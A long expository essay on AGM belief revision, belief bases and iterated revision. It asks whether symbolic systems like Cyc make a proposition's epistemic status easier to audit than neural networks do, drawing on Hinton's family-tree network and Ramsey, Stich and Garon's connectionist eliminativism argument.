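Neither Cn({*p*}) nor Cn({*p* ↔ *q*}) leaves out more than it has to, since restoring any lost belief would also restore *q*. If Ben adds ¬*q* to Cn({*p*}), he concludes that Clara is at the tower and that the tower is not in Paris. If he adds it to Cn({*p* ↔ *q*}), he concludes that she is somewhere else. He could also keep only what the two remainders have in common. After adding ¬*q*, he would believe that Clara is not in Paris and have no opinion on whether she is at the tower.

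All three results satisfy all eight postulates for revision. AGM's general method, partial meet contraction, uses a selection function to pick the best remainders and keeps the beliefs they share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when this method can produce it. The proof does not specify which selection function to use. Aravanis (2025) notes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that the postulates define a range of rational revisions rather than a unique one.

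Almost anyone in Ben's place would conclude that Clara is not at the tower, because people move far more often than towers do. Gärdenfors called the ordering of beliefs behind such choices epistemic entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry and deliberation, so a law of nature should normally outlast a single observation. Logic also limits the ordering. For example, a statement can't be more entrenched than its consequences, because giving up a consequence means giving up the statement too.

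The ordering then determines which beliefs Ben gives up. When he contracts by *q*, a belief *r* survives if "*q* or *r*" is more entrenched than *q*. If *r* is the rule *p* → *q*, then "*q* or *r*" is equivalent to the rule itself, so the rule survives if it is more entrenched than *q*. Similarly, *p* survives if "Clara is in Paris or at the tower" is more entrenched than *q*. But this sentence and the rule together imply *q*, and one of Gärdenfors's postulates requires a conjunction to be at least as entrenched as one of its parts. They therefore can't both be more entrenched than *q*, and Ben has to give up either the rule or *p*.

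Someone still has to supply the ordering. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. Cyc's staff had the same difficulty when they replaced certainty factors with comparisons between particular assertions. An AGM ordering requires more comparisons, because it must rank every pair of sentences in the language, including pairs that nobody has reason to compare.

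### Recovery, and the case for belief bases

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. It looks right when someone stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where it looks wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, she must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

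Suppose a reader believes that Cleopatra had a son, and therefore a child, only because she read it in a novel she took for history. She then gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. The Recovery postulate requires that adding this belief back would restore all her old beliefs. To satisfy it, she has to keep a conditional for each of them, including "if Cleopatra had a child, Cleopatra had a son", even though her only basis for that conditional was the novel.

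Simply dropping Recovery is not a good solution, because the other five postulates would allow someone who gives up one belief to give up everything except the truths of logic. Theorists have looked for a weaker rule against needless losses, but the most natural candidate, that a belief may be given up only if it contributed to implying *p*, entails Recovery for belief sets. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco developed a form of contraction without Recovery, called severe withdrawal. Its drawback is that unrelated beliefs are no longer independent. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of these beliefs can't be given up without losing the other. The Encyclopedia describes the search for a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as still open.

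A different response is to replace closed belief sets with belief bases. A belief base is a list, usually finite, of statements that someone holds in their own right. Other beliefs are held only because they follow from the list. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but has no reason to keep the second belief if they lose confidence in the first. A belief base gives the right result in the Cleopatra example. The reader's base contains the statements that Cleopatra had a son and that she had a daughter, and she removes both when she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. When she later accepts again that Cleopatra had a child, she does not regain the other two beliefs.

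People with the same belief set can also revise their beliefs differently because their belief bases differ. In the Encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

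Defenders of belief sets can reply that Abe and Bob have different selection functions. This gives the right answers, but it places the difference between them in how they revise their beliefs rather than in what they believe. Almeida and Casals list the same point among the criticisms of AGM: once a statement is in a belief set, nothing marks where it came from or whether it was derived. A closed belief set doesn't record epistemic status, whereas a base at least distinguishes held statements from derived ones.

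Bases have a weakness too, because the result of a revision depends on how someone divides the statements into entries. If "the tower is in Paris" and "the tower is made of iron" are separate entries, the system can remove the first and keep the second, but if one entry joins them with "and", it loses both. An engineer may accept this, or even use it to record which claims should be given up together, but careless data entry can change what the system later holds.

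The Success postulate causes a separate problem by requiring anyone who revises by the postcard's claim to believe that the tower is in Rome, however good the evidence for Paris. Doyle's system had no such rule and could reject the new claim. Belief bases allow something similar, called semi-revision, which adds the new statement even if it creates a contradiction, and then restores consistency by dropping either the new statement or some old ones. This doesn't work for belief sets, because there is only one inconsistent belief set, the set of all sentences.

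### Repeated revision

An AGM revision takes a belief set and an ordering but returns only a belief set. A second revision therefore needs a new ordering from another source, and the original postulates do not constrain how it relates to the old one.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved that, for a language with finitely many basic statements, a revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it works by ranking possible worlds from most to least plausible. The new beliefs are whatever is true in all the highest-ranked worlds that fit the new information. In the 1990s, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added principles for how the ranking itself should change. For example, learning *p* should not change the relative order of the worlds where *p* is true, or of the worlds where *p* is false.

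These principles still allow many methods of revision. Suppose a tourist expects dry weather and a working lift at the tower. Rain would surprise her less than a broken lift, and both together would surprise her most. She then reads that the lift is broken. Conservative revision moves only the most plausible broken-lift world, the dry one, to the top of her plausibility ranking. Lexicographic revision moves both broken-lift worlds above the other two and keeps the order within each pair.

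```
rank   before            conservative      lexicographic
0      dry, working      dry, broken       dry, broken
1      rain, working     dry, working      rain, broken
2      dry, broken       rain, working     dry, working
3      rain, broken      rain, broken      rain, working
```

In both cases, she now believes that it is dry and the lift is broken. Then she looks out the window and sees rain. Under conservative revision, the most plausible rainy world is the one where the lift works, so she stops believing that the lift is broken. Under lexicographic revision, she keeps that belief.

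In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) compares several ways of changing numerical ranks and argues for one that produces the lexicographic column here. The ranks also measure how firmly someone holds a belief, since a firmer belief stays true even in quite implausible worlds. Aravanis, who models the training of small neural networks as a series of such revisions, reports work in learning theory by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets on whether a learner who keeps receiving information eventually arrives at the truth. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision succeeds on every problem that any learning method could solve. Conservative revision fails on some of them, so changing as little as possible at each step can make a learner worse off in the long run.

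Lexicographic revision gives too much weight to the latest report. It ranks every world that fits the report above every world that does not, even if the report is a rumour. Truth maintenance systems handle repeated change better because they keep old justifications, so a later change can restore an earlier conclusion. But they are not based on a general theory of which conclusions should be restored.

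### The cost of computing a revision

Belief sets are infinite, so a program has to work with a finite base or some other finite description. Even then, revision is hard to compute, partly because there can be so many remainders. If a base contains twenty pairs of statements and the system learns that at least one statement in each pair is false, it can give up either member of each pair, which makes 2²⁰ minimal revisions, or more than a million. A cautious system that accepts only what follows from all of them has to take every one into account.

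In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied how hard it is to decide whether a statement follows from a knowledge base after a revision. They worked in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary deduction is already hard in the worst case, but a counterexample, a possible world in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, is easy to check. After a revision, the counterexample must also depart as little as possible from the old beliefs. Checking it therefore requires showing that no other world departs less, which is another search. For most of the revision methods they studied, they placed the problem one level above ordinary deduction in the standard hierarchy of difficulty.

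These are worst-case results, and practical systems avoid much of this computation. Almeida and Casals describe approximate methods that give up some of AGM's guarantees for speed. A truth maintenance system follows only the inferences that the problem solver has reported, so two conflicting statements can both stay IN indefinitely if the problem solver never derives the contradiction. This violates AGM, but Cyc's developers accepted the same kind of incompleteness to save computation.

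### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

A new statement can conflict with an old one because the old one was wrong, or because it was right and the world has since changed. The AGM operations have no explicit representation of time and deal with the first case. In 1991 Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the second case, which they called update, needs its own postulates.

Suppose a tower has a north lift and an east lift, and a visitor knows that exactly one of them is running. A guard tells her that the east lift is running. This conflicts with nothing she believes, so she revises her beliefs by adding it, as the Vacuity postulate requires, and can conclude that the north lift is not running.

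Now suppose the guard tells her that mechanics have just started the east lift. She should conclude that the east lift is running and that the north lift may be too, since starting one does not affect the other. This is update, and Vacuity gives the wrong answer for it. The correct method is to work out how the mechanics' action would have changed each situation she considered possible. If the north lift had been running, both are running now, and if the east lift had already been running, nothing has changed.

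Planning programs had handled simple changes of this kind since the early 1970s. As Almeida and Casals describe it, the planner STRIPS lists the statements to add and delete for each action and leaves everything else unchanged. This works for actions whose effects someone has written down in advance.

Whether a statement is dropped because it was wrong or because the world changed also affects how much to trust its source. If the Eiffel Tower turns out to have been in Rome all along, a guidebook that placed it in Paris was wrong, and its other claims deserve less trust. If engineers move the tower to Rome, the guidebook was right when it was printed, and a reader can still rely on it for the tower's history. In Doyle's system, the node for Paris would be OUT in both cases, so the label alone would not show which had happened. To keep the difference, a system has to attach times to its statements,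 so that "the tower was in Paris in 1995" stays IN after the move but becomes OUT after the correction.

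## The argument that explicit statements make epistemic status easier to classify

A symbolic system may know less than a neural network and still have an advantage over it, because people can more easily tell what the system treats as established and what it only assumes. The argument for this advantage has five steps:

1. A symbolic system stores each proposition as a separate item.
2. An item can carry a label, such as "true by default", and other statements can be about it, for example to give its source.
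3. The system uses these labels when it draws inferences.
4. Anyone who wants to know a proposition's status can therefore look it up.
5. A neural network has no such item. Researchers have to infer the status from the network's answers or activations, and that measurement can be wrong.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it can be true even if lookups in a symbolic system are sometimes slow, but it fails if they return something other than epistemic status.

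### Who makes the argument

Lenat and Marcus come closest to making the whole argument. They list sixteen abilities that an AI system should have before people trust it where mistakes are costly, and four of these concern epistemic status. One is explanation, which means that a user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should reach more and more basic statements, each with a known source. Another is defeasibility, the ability to revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives. In critical applications, the system might also have to notify people when it withdraws an answer it gave them. The other two are the use of contexts, such as Cyc's microtheories, and meta-knowledge, or knowledge about its own knowledge. The system should record where each fact came from, avoid presenting wild guesses as confidently as well-supported answers, and be able to explain why its answer has changed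 since yesterday.

Cyc returns a full trace of each argument it finds, including the source of every fact and rule. Lenat and Marcus place language models at the opposite extreme, with neither knowledge nor reasoning in explicit form. They describe a physician who got a surprising answer from ChatGPT and asked for a reference. ChatGPT named a real journal and real authors, but the article did not exist. Cyc can answer such a request from a stored note, whereas ChatGPT generated more text, which could be wrong in the same way as its first answer. Many chatbots can now search the web and link to real pages, but those sources come from the search, not from the model's weights.

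Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) go further in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, claiming that language models "cannot serve as repositories of knowledge" for AI agents because, after a false answer, there is no knowledge base or reasoning trace to inspect and correct. If they mean that nobody can correct a fact in the weights, the claim is too strong, since model-editing methods exist, though they are less direct than rewriting a sentence. Nirenburg and colleagues still used a language model, Claude 4.5, to draft new entries for OntoAgent, their symbolic system.

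Some people concerned with the safety of advanced AI also want to use explicit statements to interpret neural networks. *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, a funding proposal that builds on an earlier suggestion to buy out Cyc, describes a possible interface with human-readable concepts on one side and the network's contents on the other. The concepts need unambiguous labels. English words would be a poor choice because "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for pigs, but a system like Cyc can have a separate symbol for each meaning. Researchers could then test a proposed match between symbols and parts of the network by checking whether the network is consistent with Cyc's assertions about those symbols.

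When the original suggestion appeared online, one reader replied that language models can already generate common-sense knowledge in bulk, so a hand-written collection might add little. The proposer would accept such knowledge from any source, but didn't see how an algorithm could produce hundreds of thousands of clear labels without people to write them. The OntoAgent experiment suggests that a model can now at least draft such labels. However, a collection written by one language model may contain the same mistakes as the network it is supposed to help interpret.

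The labels supply only a vocabulary, no matter who writes them. Researchers would still have to measure which part of the network corresponds to which symbol, and whether the network treats a given proposition as known or doubtful. The proposal therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty in step 5.

### Most conclusions have no entry

Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's tens of millions of assertions would yield tens of billions of new conclusions. Only about one in a thousand of the combined assertions and conclusions would then have its own entry. For example, Cyc can infer how many thumbs Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, but nobody entered that answer or labelled its epistemic status.

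A symbolic system therefore has to compute the status of most propositions. Suppose a system has three labels, which are, from strongest to weakest, "measured", "reported" and "assumed". One simple rule gives each argument the weakest label among its premises, and gives the conclusion the label of its best argument:

status(*c*) = max over arguments *A* for *c* of [ min over premises *p* in *A* of status(*p*) ]

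Two arguments might support the conclusion that the Eiffel Tower is in France. The first combines a guidebook's claim that the tower is in Paris (reported) with the position of Paris on a survey map (measured), so it supports the conclusion only as "reported". The second uses the same map and a surveyor's coordinates for the tower, which are both "measured", so the conclusion is "measured" too. But if the inference engine runs out of time before it finds the second argument, it returns "reported". Conversely, an engine that misses an argument *against* a conclusion will make that conclusion look better supported than it is.

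The rule is also crude because it treats an argument with a hundred reported premises like an argument with one. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and an argument that long is much more likely to contain a false premise than a short one.

Defenders can reply that the system also returns the argument it used. An auditor can see that the first argument relied on a guidebook, check the other premises and let the engine search for longer. De Kleer's assumption-based system would also show which other sets of assumptions support the conclusion. A wrong measurement of a network's doubt comes with no argument to inspect. This is a good reply, but it replaces the lookup in step 4 with a calculation that people can check, and the auditor can only check the arguments the engine found.

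### A label shows what someone assigned

Suppose Anna copies a claim from a guidebook and marks it "measured" by mistake. A query will correctly return that label, but the claim has weaker support than a measurement would give it.

Automatic checks catch some errors. In OntoAgent, devices can have only physical objects as parts, so when someone proposes that an electrical panel contains circuit breakers, a check confirms that a circuit breaker is a physical object. On its own, this check would also accept a teapot as a part of the panel, because it tests whether a new entry is consistent with existing ones, not whether it is true. If a new entry contradicts a more general one, the designers want a person to review it, because it may be a legitimate exception, as with penguins, which are birds but can't fly. Nirenburg and colleagues report that in their first experiment the language model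 carried out every step of the process, including steps that symbolic code could have handled. The label "validated" on an explicit entry can therefore depend on a neural network's output.

Errors can also enter when someone first puts a belief into words. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that language often forces people to commit to something more exact than they had in mind. In his example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks, "How many?" People who write rules for a symbolic system face much the same problem. They have to turn "People love their children" into a formula about every person and every child, and give it one of the status labels that the designers provided.

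John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) offers a partial defence of such rough categories. It argues that concepts like belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to reject them because nobody can define them for every imaginable case. Similarly, a label like "reported" is useful for guidebooks even if nobody can decide whether it applies to a surveyor who reports her own measurements.

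Defenders can also point out that explicit steps give people more to test. In one medical project, researchers had databases linking patients' genetic mutations with their diseases, but the statistical correlations were very noisy. Cyc searched for a causal chain behind each correlation. One chain ran from a mutation to a nearby gene, to the protein that gene produces, and about ten steps later to a bone resorption problem that would explain a patient's early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the database. A bare correlation with a confidence score would not have given them a reason to check vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often such predictions were correct.

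### A name can suggest more than the program does

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about what he called wishful mnemonics. He said, as quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

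His test also works for epistemic status. The two columns below contain the same statements, first with readable names and then without:

```
r1.  at(EiffelTower, Paris)       r1.  G17(G4, G9)
     known(r1)                         G52(r1)
r2.  at(EiffelTower, Rome)        r2.  G17(G4, G11)
     rumour(r2)                        G53(r2)
r3.  known(x), rumour(y)          r3.  G52(x), G53(y)
       →  prefer(x, y)                   →  G60(x, y)
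```

If the programmer has set the engine to settle conflicts by "prefer" in one system and by "G60" in the other, both systems will choose Paris. Without r3, the words "known" and "rumour" would have no effect, and the engine would have no basis for choosing r1 over r2. Even with r3, G52 only makes the engine prefer one statement to another. The programmer could have written the same rule with the labels "recent" and "old". Step 3, the claim that inference uses the labels, must therefore be checked in each system, because a reassuring name is not evidence for it.

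Names can also mislead about a statement's content. In OntoAgent, the word "holder", as in a fuse holder, maps to the concept CONTAINER with the added property that people use it to hold things. Nirenburg and colleagues treat a match between a word and a concept's name as weak evidence of meaning, because their concept names do not regularly follow English usage.

Defenders can reply that anyone can search for every rule that mentions G52 and see how the system uses the label. As more rules use it, fewer meanings fit them all. Dennett makes a similar point about thermostats. A simple thermostat's internal states could just as well regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers add a camera that recognises shivering people, the ability to buy fuel and some facts about geography, it becomes very hard to find another job the device could do. Similarly, if a hundred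 rules use G52 to decide which sources to trust, which statements to withdraw and when to warn a user, it can hardly mean "recent".

The reply works better for status labels than for names like "EiffelTower". A status label functions mostly inside the system, where the rules can be inspected. But the thermostat's states are about a room partly because the thermostat is physically connected to that room, and the symbol "EiffelTower" in a typical knowledge base has no such connection to the tower.

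### Some beliefs are not stored anywhere

On Dennett's account, a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. It believes that *p* if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes the belief that *p*. The system need not store a sentence for *p*. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, uses the term "tacit" representation for cases where it makes sense to attribute a belief to a system that contains no explicit representation of it.

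Symbolic programs can have tacit beliefs too. Suppose a travel planner checks every museum's opening hours before it books a ticket, but its code skips this check for outdoor landmarks. It will book the Eiffel Tower for any day, even during a strike, as if the tower never closed. The knowledge base contains no statement of this assumption that could be labelled, so an auditor who reads only the labelled statements will miss it.

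Defenders can reply that this is bad design, and that the programmer should move the assumption into a statement where people can see and correct it. McCarthy proposed the advice taker partly for this reason. Moving the assumption helps in any particular case, but some assumptions will always remain in the code, because some code has to apply the statements. Step 1 is therefore true only of the propositions that somebody chose to write down.

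A more ambitious reply is that any system with a wide range of beliefs must store them in something like sentences. Dennett sets out the case for this himself. When engineers give a system slightly more to do, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite, yet people can keep learning new words and theories almost without limit, so the brain must have an economical and extendable way of representing things. The only known model of such a system is a human language. Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct, but he denied that it was obvious, and he noted that every detailed model of this kind had so far run into the same rapid growth in complexity.

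In 1981 much of the argument's force came from the lack of a plausible alternative. Language models have weakened it, because they handle an open-ended range of sentences that nobody wrote into them. They may still contain something sentence-like, but researchers would have to find it by experiment.

### What a network would have to match

The objections leave a narrower claim, that people can inspect and audit a well-designed symbolic system. They can find a stored statement, see where it came from, follow the steps from it to a conclusion, and correct it. This doesn't make the statements true or the system competent. Lenat and Marcus grant that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that it converses less well than ChatGPT. The claim also leaves open whether networks have epistemic states that are merely harder to see.

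Connectionists don't need to find a stored sentence to argue that a network represents doubt about a proposition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a common view that a mental state counts as a belief because of what typically causes it, how it affects action, and how it interacts with other mental states. Applied to doubt, this view suggests three tests for a network. Some internal state should change when the evidence for the proposition changes. That state should affect the network's inferences, so that doubt about where the Eiffel Tower is also weakens the conclusion that visitors pay in euros. And if researchers alter the state directly, the network's answers should become correspondingly more or less cautious.

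Passing these tests would show that the network has something like an epistemic status for the proposition. For an audit, researchers must also be able to read that status reliably. The philosopher David Chalmers has made reading such attitudes from AI systems a research goal. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the network's activations. The probe would have to work on new subjects and wordings, with a known error rate. It would also have to distinguish between properties that usually occur together. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true, widely repeated and easy to predict, so a probe that classifies it correctly could be responding to any of these properties. Common misconceptions make a better test because they are widely repeated but false.

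A symbolic system's record of what supports each claim is the hardest part for a neural network to match. A degree of doubt, like a certainty factor in MYCIN, does not show where a claim came from. A network would also have to keep some trace of its sources or get explicit statements from outside, as in Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would keep what people have claimed separate from what is true.

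## How early neural networks stored propositions, and whether they held beliefs

A neural network would be easier to audit if people could separate one fact in its weights from all the others. In an associative memory, the simplest kind of network, anyone can check by hand how far this is possible.

### Two facts in the same weights

The pattern associator that linked the Eiffel Tower question to "Paris" was an associative memory with a single fact in it. To store several facts, the network adds up the weights for each. If each question is a column of numbers *k*, called the key, and each answer is a column *v*, called the value, the table of weights is

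*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + …

The ᵀ turns a column into a row, so *vk*ᵀ is a table in which each entry is one number from the value multiplied by one number from the key. To recall a fact, the network multiplies *W* by its key:

*Wk*₁ = *v*₁(*k*₁·*k*₁) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*k*₁) + …

The dot product *k*₂·*k*₁ measures how much two keys overlap by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If all keys have length 1, then *k*₁·*k*₁ = 1, so the first term is the correct answer and the remaining terms are error.

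Let (1, 1) stand for Paris and (1, −1) for Tokyo. Give the Eiffel Tower the key (0.6, 0.8) and the Tokyo Tower the key (0.8, −0.6). The overlap is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The weights are:

```
Eiffel Tower, Paris      Tokyo Tower, Tokyo       both facts
  0.6    0.8               0.8   −0.6              1.4    0.2
  0.6    0.8        +     −0.8    0.6       =     −0.2    1.4
```

For the Eiffel Tower, the first output is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, and the second is −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1. These outputs exactly match the pattern for Paris, although all four weights also help to store the fact about Tokyo.

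A network that represents similar questions by similar patterns will give the Eiffel Tower and the Tokyo Tower overlapping keys. If the Tokyo Tower's key is (1, 0), its overlap with the Eiffel Tower's key is 0.6. Recall for the Eiffel Tower then gives (1, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −1) = (1.6, 0.4), which is still closer to Paris than to Tokyo. A third tower, the Tokyo Skytree, has the key (−0.28, 0.96), which also has an overlap of 0.6 with the Eiffel Tower's key. Storing it changes the output to (2.2, −0.2), which is closer to Tokyo, so the network gets the Eiffel Tower's location wrong even though every fact stored in it is true.

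Longer keys reduce this interference. Two random keys of 10,000 numbers each typically overlap by about 0.01. But some overlap is useful, because it lets a network respond to a new question as it does to similar ones.

In the first example, subtracting the left-hand table from the total removes the Eiffel Tower fact completely and leaves the Tokyo fact intact. So a fact can be spread over every weight and still be removed on its own. But the person removing it must already know its key and value. These can't be worked out from the total, because other pairs of patterns would have produced the same four weights.

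The memory also has a crude measure of strength. If someone stores the Eiffel Tower fact twice, the output doubles to (2, 2). But, like MYCIN's certainty factors, this measure gives copied reports as much weight as independent ones.

### Hinton's family trees

In these examples a person chose the patterns. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could develop useful patterns by itself. He used two invented families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same shape of family tree. Each fact linked a person, a relation and another person, such as "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer". The network received the first two items and had to produce the third.

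Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts by back-propagation. This method compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the 100 facts, the network got most or all of the other four right, depending on its random starting weights.

The network had a separate input unit for each person, so the input did not indicate that Colin was English or belonged to the youngest generation. The input units fed into six hidden units, which lie between input and output and have no meaning assigned in advance. Hinton examined the weights into these units and found that one mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another responded to a person's generation, and another to the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality,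 so English people had patterns similar to those of their Italian counterparts, and facts about one family helped the network answer questions about the other.

A symbolic system could identify Colin's aunt from a rule about parents and their sisters, and could display the derivation. Hinton's network instead combined features of Colin with features of the aunt relation. Some of its hidden units stood for recognisable properties of people, but none stood for a whole proposition such as "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer".

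### Beliefs as separate, active states

If human memory works like this, it is unclear what a belief would be. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, there are no beliefs.

"Folk psychology" is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory and find three assumptions about beliefs in it, which together they call propositional modularity:

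- Beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap and have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and people use that content to generalise, for instance when they expect anyone who sees a dog nearby to believe that there is a dog nearby.
- Beliefs help cause other beliefs and behaviour, and on a given occasion some are active while others are not.

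They illustrate the last assumption with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People normally assume that one of these explanations is correct.

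Older models of memory fit these assumptions. One is the semantic network, a symbolic model despite its name, which gives each proposition its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others. If a search ends without reaching the node for "cats have paws", that proposition played no part in the answer.

The argument applies only to connectionist models that store information in a widely distributed way and whose hidden units can't naturally be interpreted as symbols. The modeller must also offer the network as an account of thinking itself. If the network only described how brain tissue runs a symbolic program, the program could still contain beliefs.

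### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. That makes 68 weights, plus five biases, which are learned numbers added to a unit's total. The first eight inputs encode an animal and the last eight a property:

```
Dogs have fur.       11000011 00001111    true
Cats have paws.      11001100 00110011    true
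Fish have gills.     11110000 00000011    true
Fish have fleas.     11110000 00111111    false
Dogs have scales.    11000011 00110000    false
```

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a network trained by back-propagation on ten true and six false propositions, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

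No part of Network A represents only "Dogs have fur". Many weights and all four hidden units contribute to each answer, and each weight helps to encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used "Dogs have fur" when it judged some other proposition, though the same question has a clear answer in the semantic network.

They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. They add that countless other networks could encode that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that connectionist theory can describe. If people are like these networks, those who believe that dogs have fur have nothing in common that a connectionist psychologist could make laws about.

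The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would usually also differ widely if they started from different random weights. A more direct test would have been to add the seventeenth proposition to the trained Network A and trace what changed.

Network A has a minimal epistemic status because it accepts some propositions and rejects others. An output near 0.5 might suggest doubt, but its makers trained it only on clear cases and gave it no information about sources.

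The claim that beliefs do not exist is much stronger than the claim that people have misunderstood them. Copernicus corrected what astronomers thought about the planets, but he did not show that there were no planets. In contrast, scientists concluded that caloric, the fluid once supposed to explain heat, did not exist, because molecular motion was too unlike an elastic fluid to count as the same thing. Ramsey and colleagues think that the change from beliefs to distributed networks would resemble the loss of caloric, but they have no general rule for such cases and call the decision a judgment call.

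Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that if human memory works like Network A, people don't have beliefs. They don't claim that it does work this way, and they note that someone who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can reverse the argument and reject the models. *From connectionism to eliminativism*, an earlier commentary by Stich, linked the radical conclusion to models that succeed with both intuitive and conscious thinking, which demands far more than storing sixteen sentences about animals, as Network A does.

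### Where a network might keep a belief

Some critics doubted that such networks could ever hold thousands of propositions, or learn one at a time as Henry does when someone tells him where the keys are. Ramsey and colleagues could accept this, because their conditional claim would still be true if the models failed as accounts of human memory.

A more serious objection is that networks may store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument. They can't prove that there isn't one, and they leave it to their critics to find it.

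The associative memory is a simple example that supports the critics, since subtraction removes one fact from weights that many facts share. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, mentions another small distributed network, by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a modeller can add or delete a single representation. These examples show that distributed storage does not rule out such a code, but they do not show that Network A has one.

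Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested looking for beliefs in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values mark a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, which might count as the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though they seldom think about it, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time.

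Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even while it is dry. The reply is that these dispositions cannot act separately because they all depend on the same weights. Nothing in the network therefore corresponds to Clouseau using his belief about the train but not the one about the hotel.

This may be a good reason not to call a pattern of activation a belief, but it matters less for an audit. An auditor can present the proposition to the network and examine the pattern while it lasts. The pattern has to show reliably how the network treats the proposition, but it doesn't have to persist.

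Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that real beliefs are less separate than Ramsey and colleagues assume. A belief explains an action only together with other beliefs, desires and skills, and if these change enough, so does the content of the belief. Corbí therefore accepts that the representations in a network may be active to different degrees. Clouseau's belief about the train could then be mainly responsible for his conclusion without being the only belief that contributed to it.

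The philosopher Andy Clark tried to preserve the idea that beliefs cause actions without finding a separate state for each belief. Stich describes this view, "dog-legged realism", in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Clark first asks whether a being can have beliefs at all, which requires it to grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life. He then identifies which beliefs caused an action by asking whether the being would have acted the same way without them. If a man sees a car crash and calls 999, his belief that there has been a crash caused the call, because he would not have called without it. His belief that cats have fur did not cause the call, because he would have called anyway.

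Stich objects that this test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose that Clouseau actually reasoned from his belief that the train was out of service. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test then implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was.

The same difficulty arises when two stones are thrown at a window and the first breaks it. The second would have broken it a moment later, but nobody infers that the first did nothing. So the example shows a weakness in Clark's test for causes rather than a special problem with beliefs. However, a high-speed camera could show which stone reached the window first, and nobody has described a comparable record of Clouseau's reasoning in a network like A.

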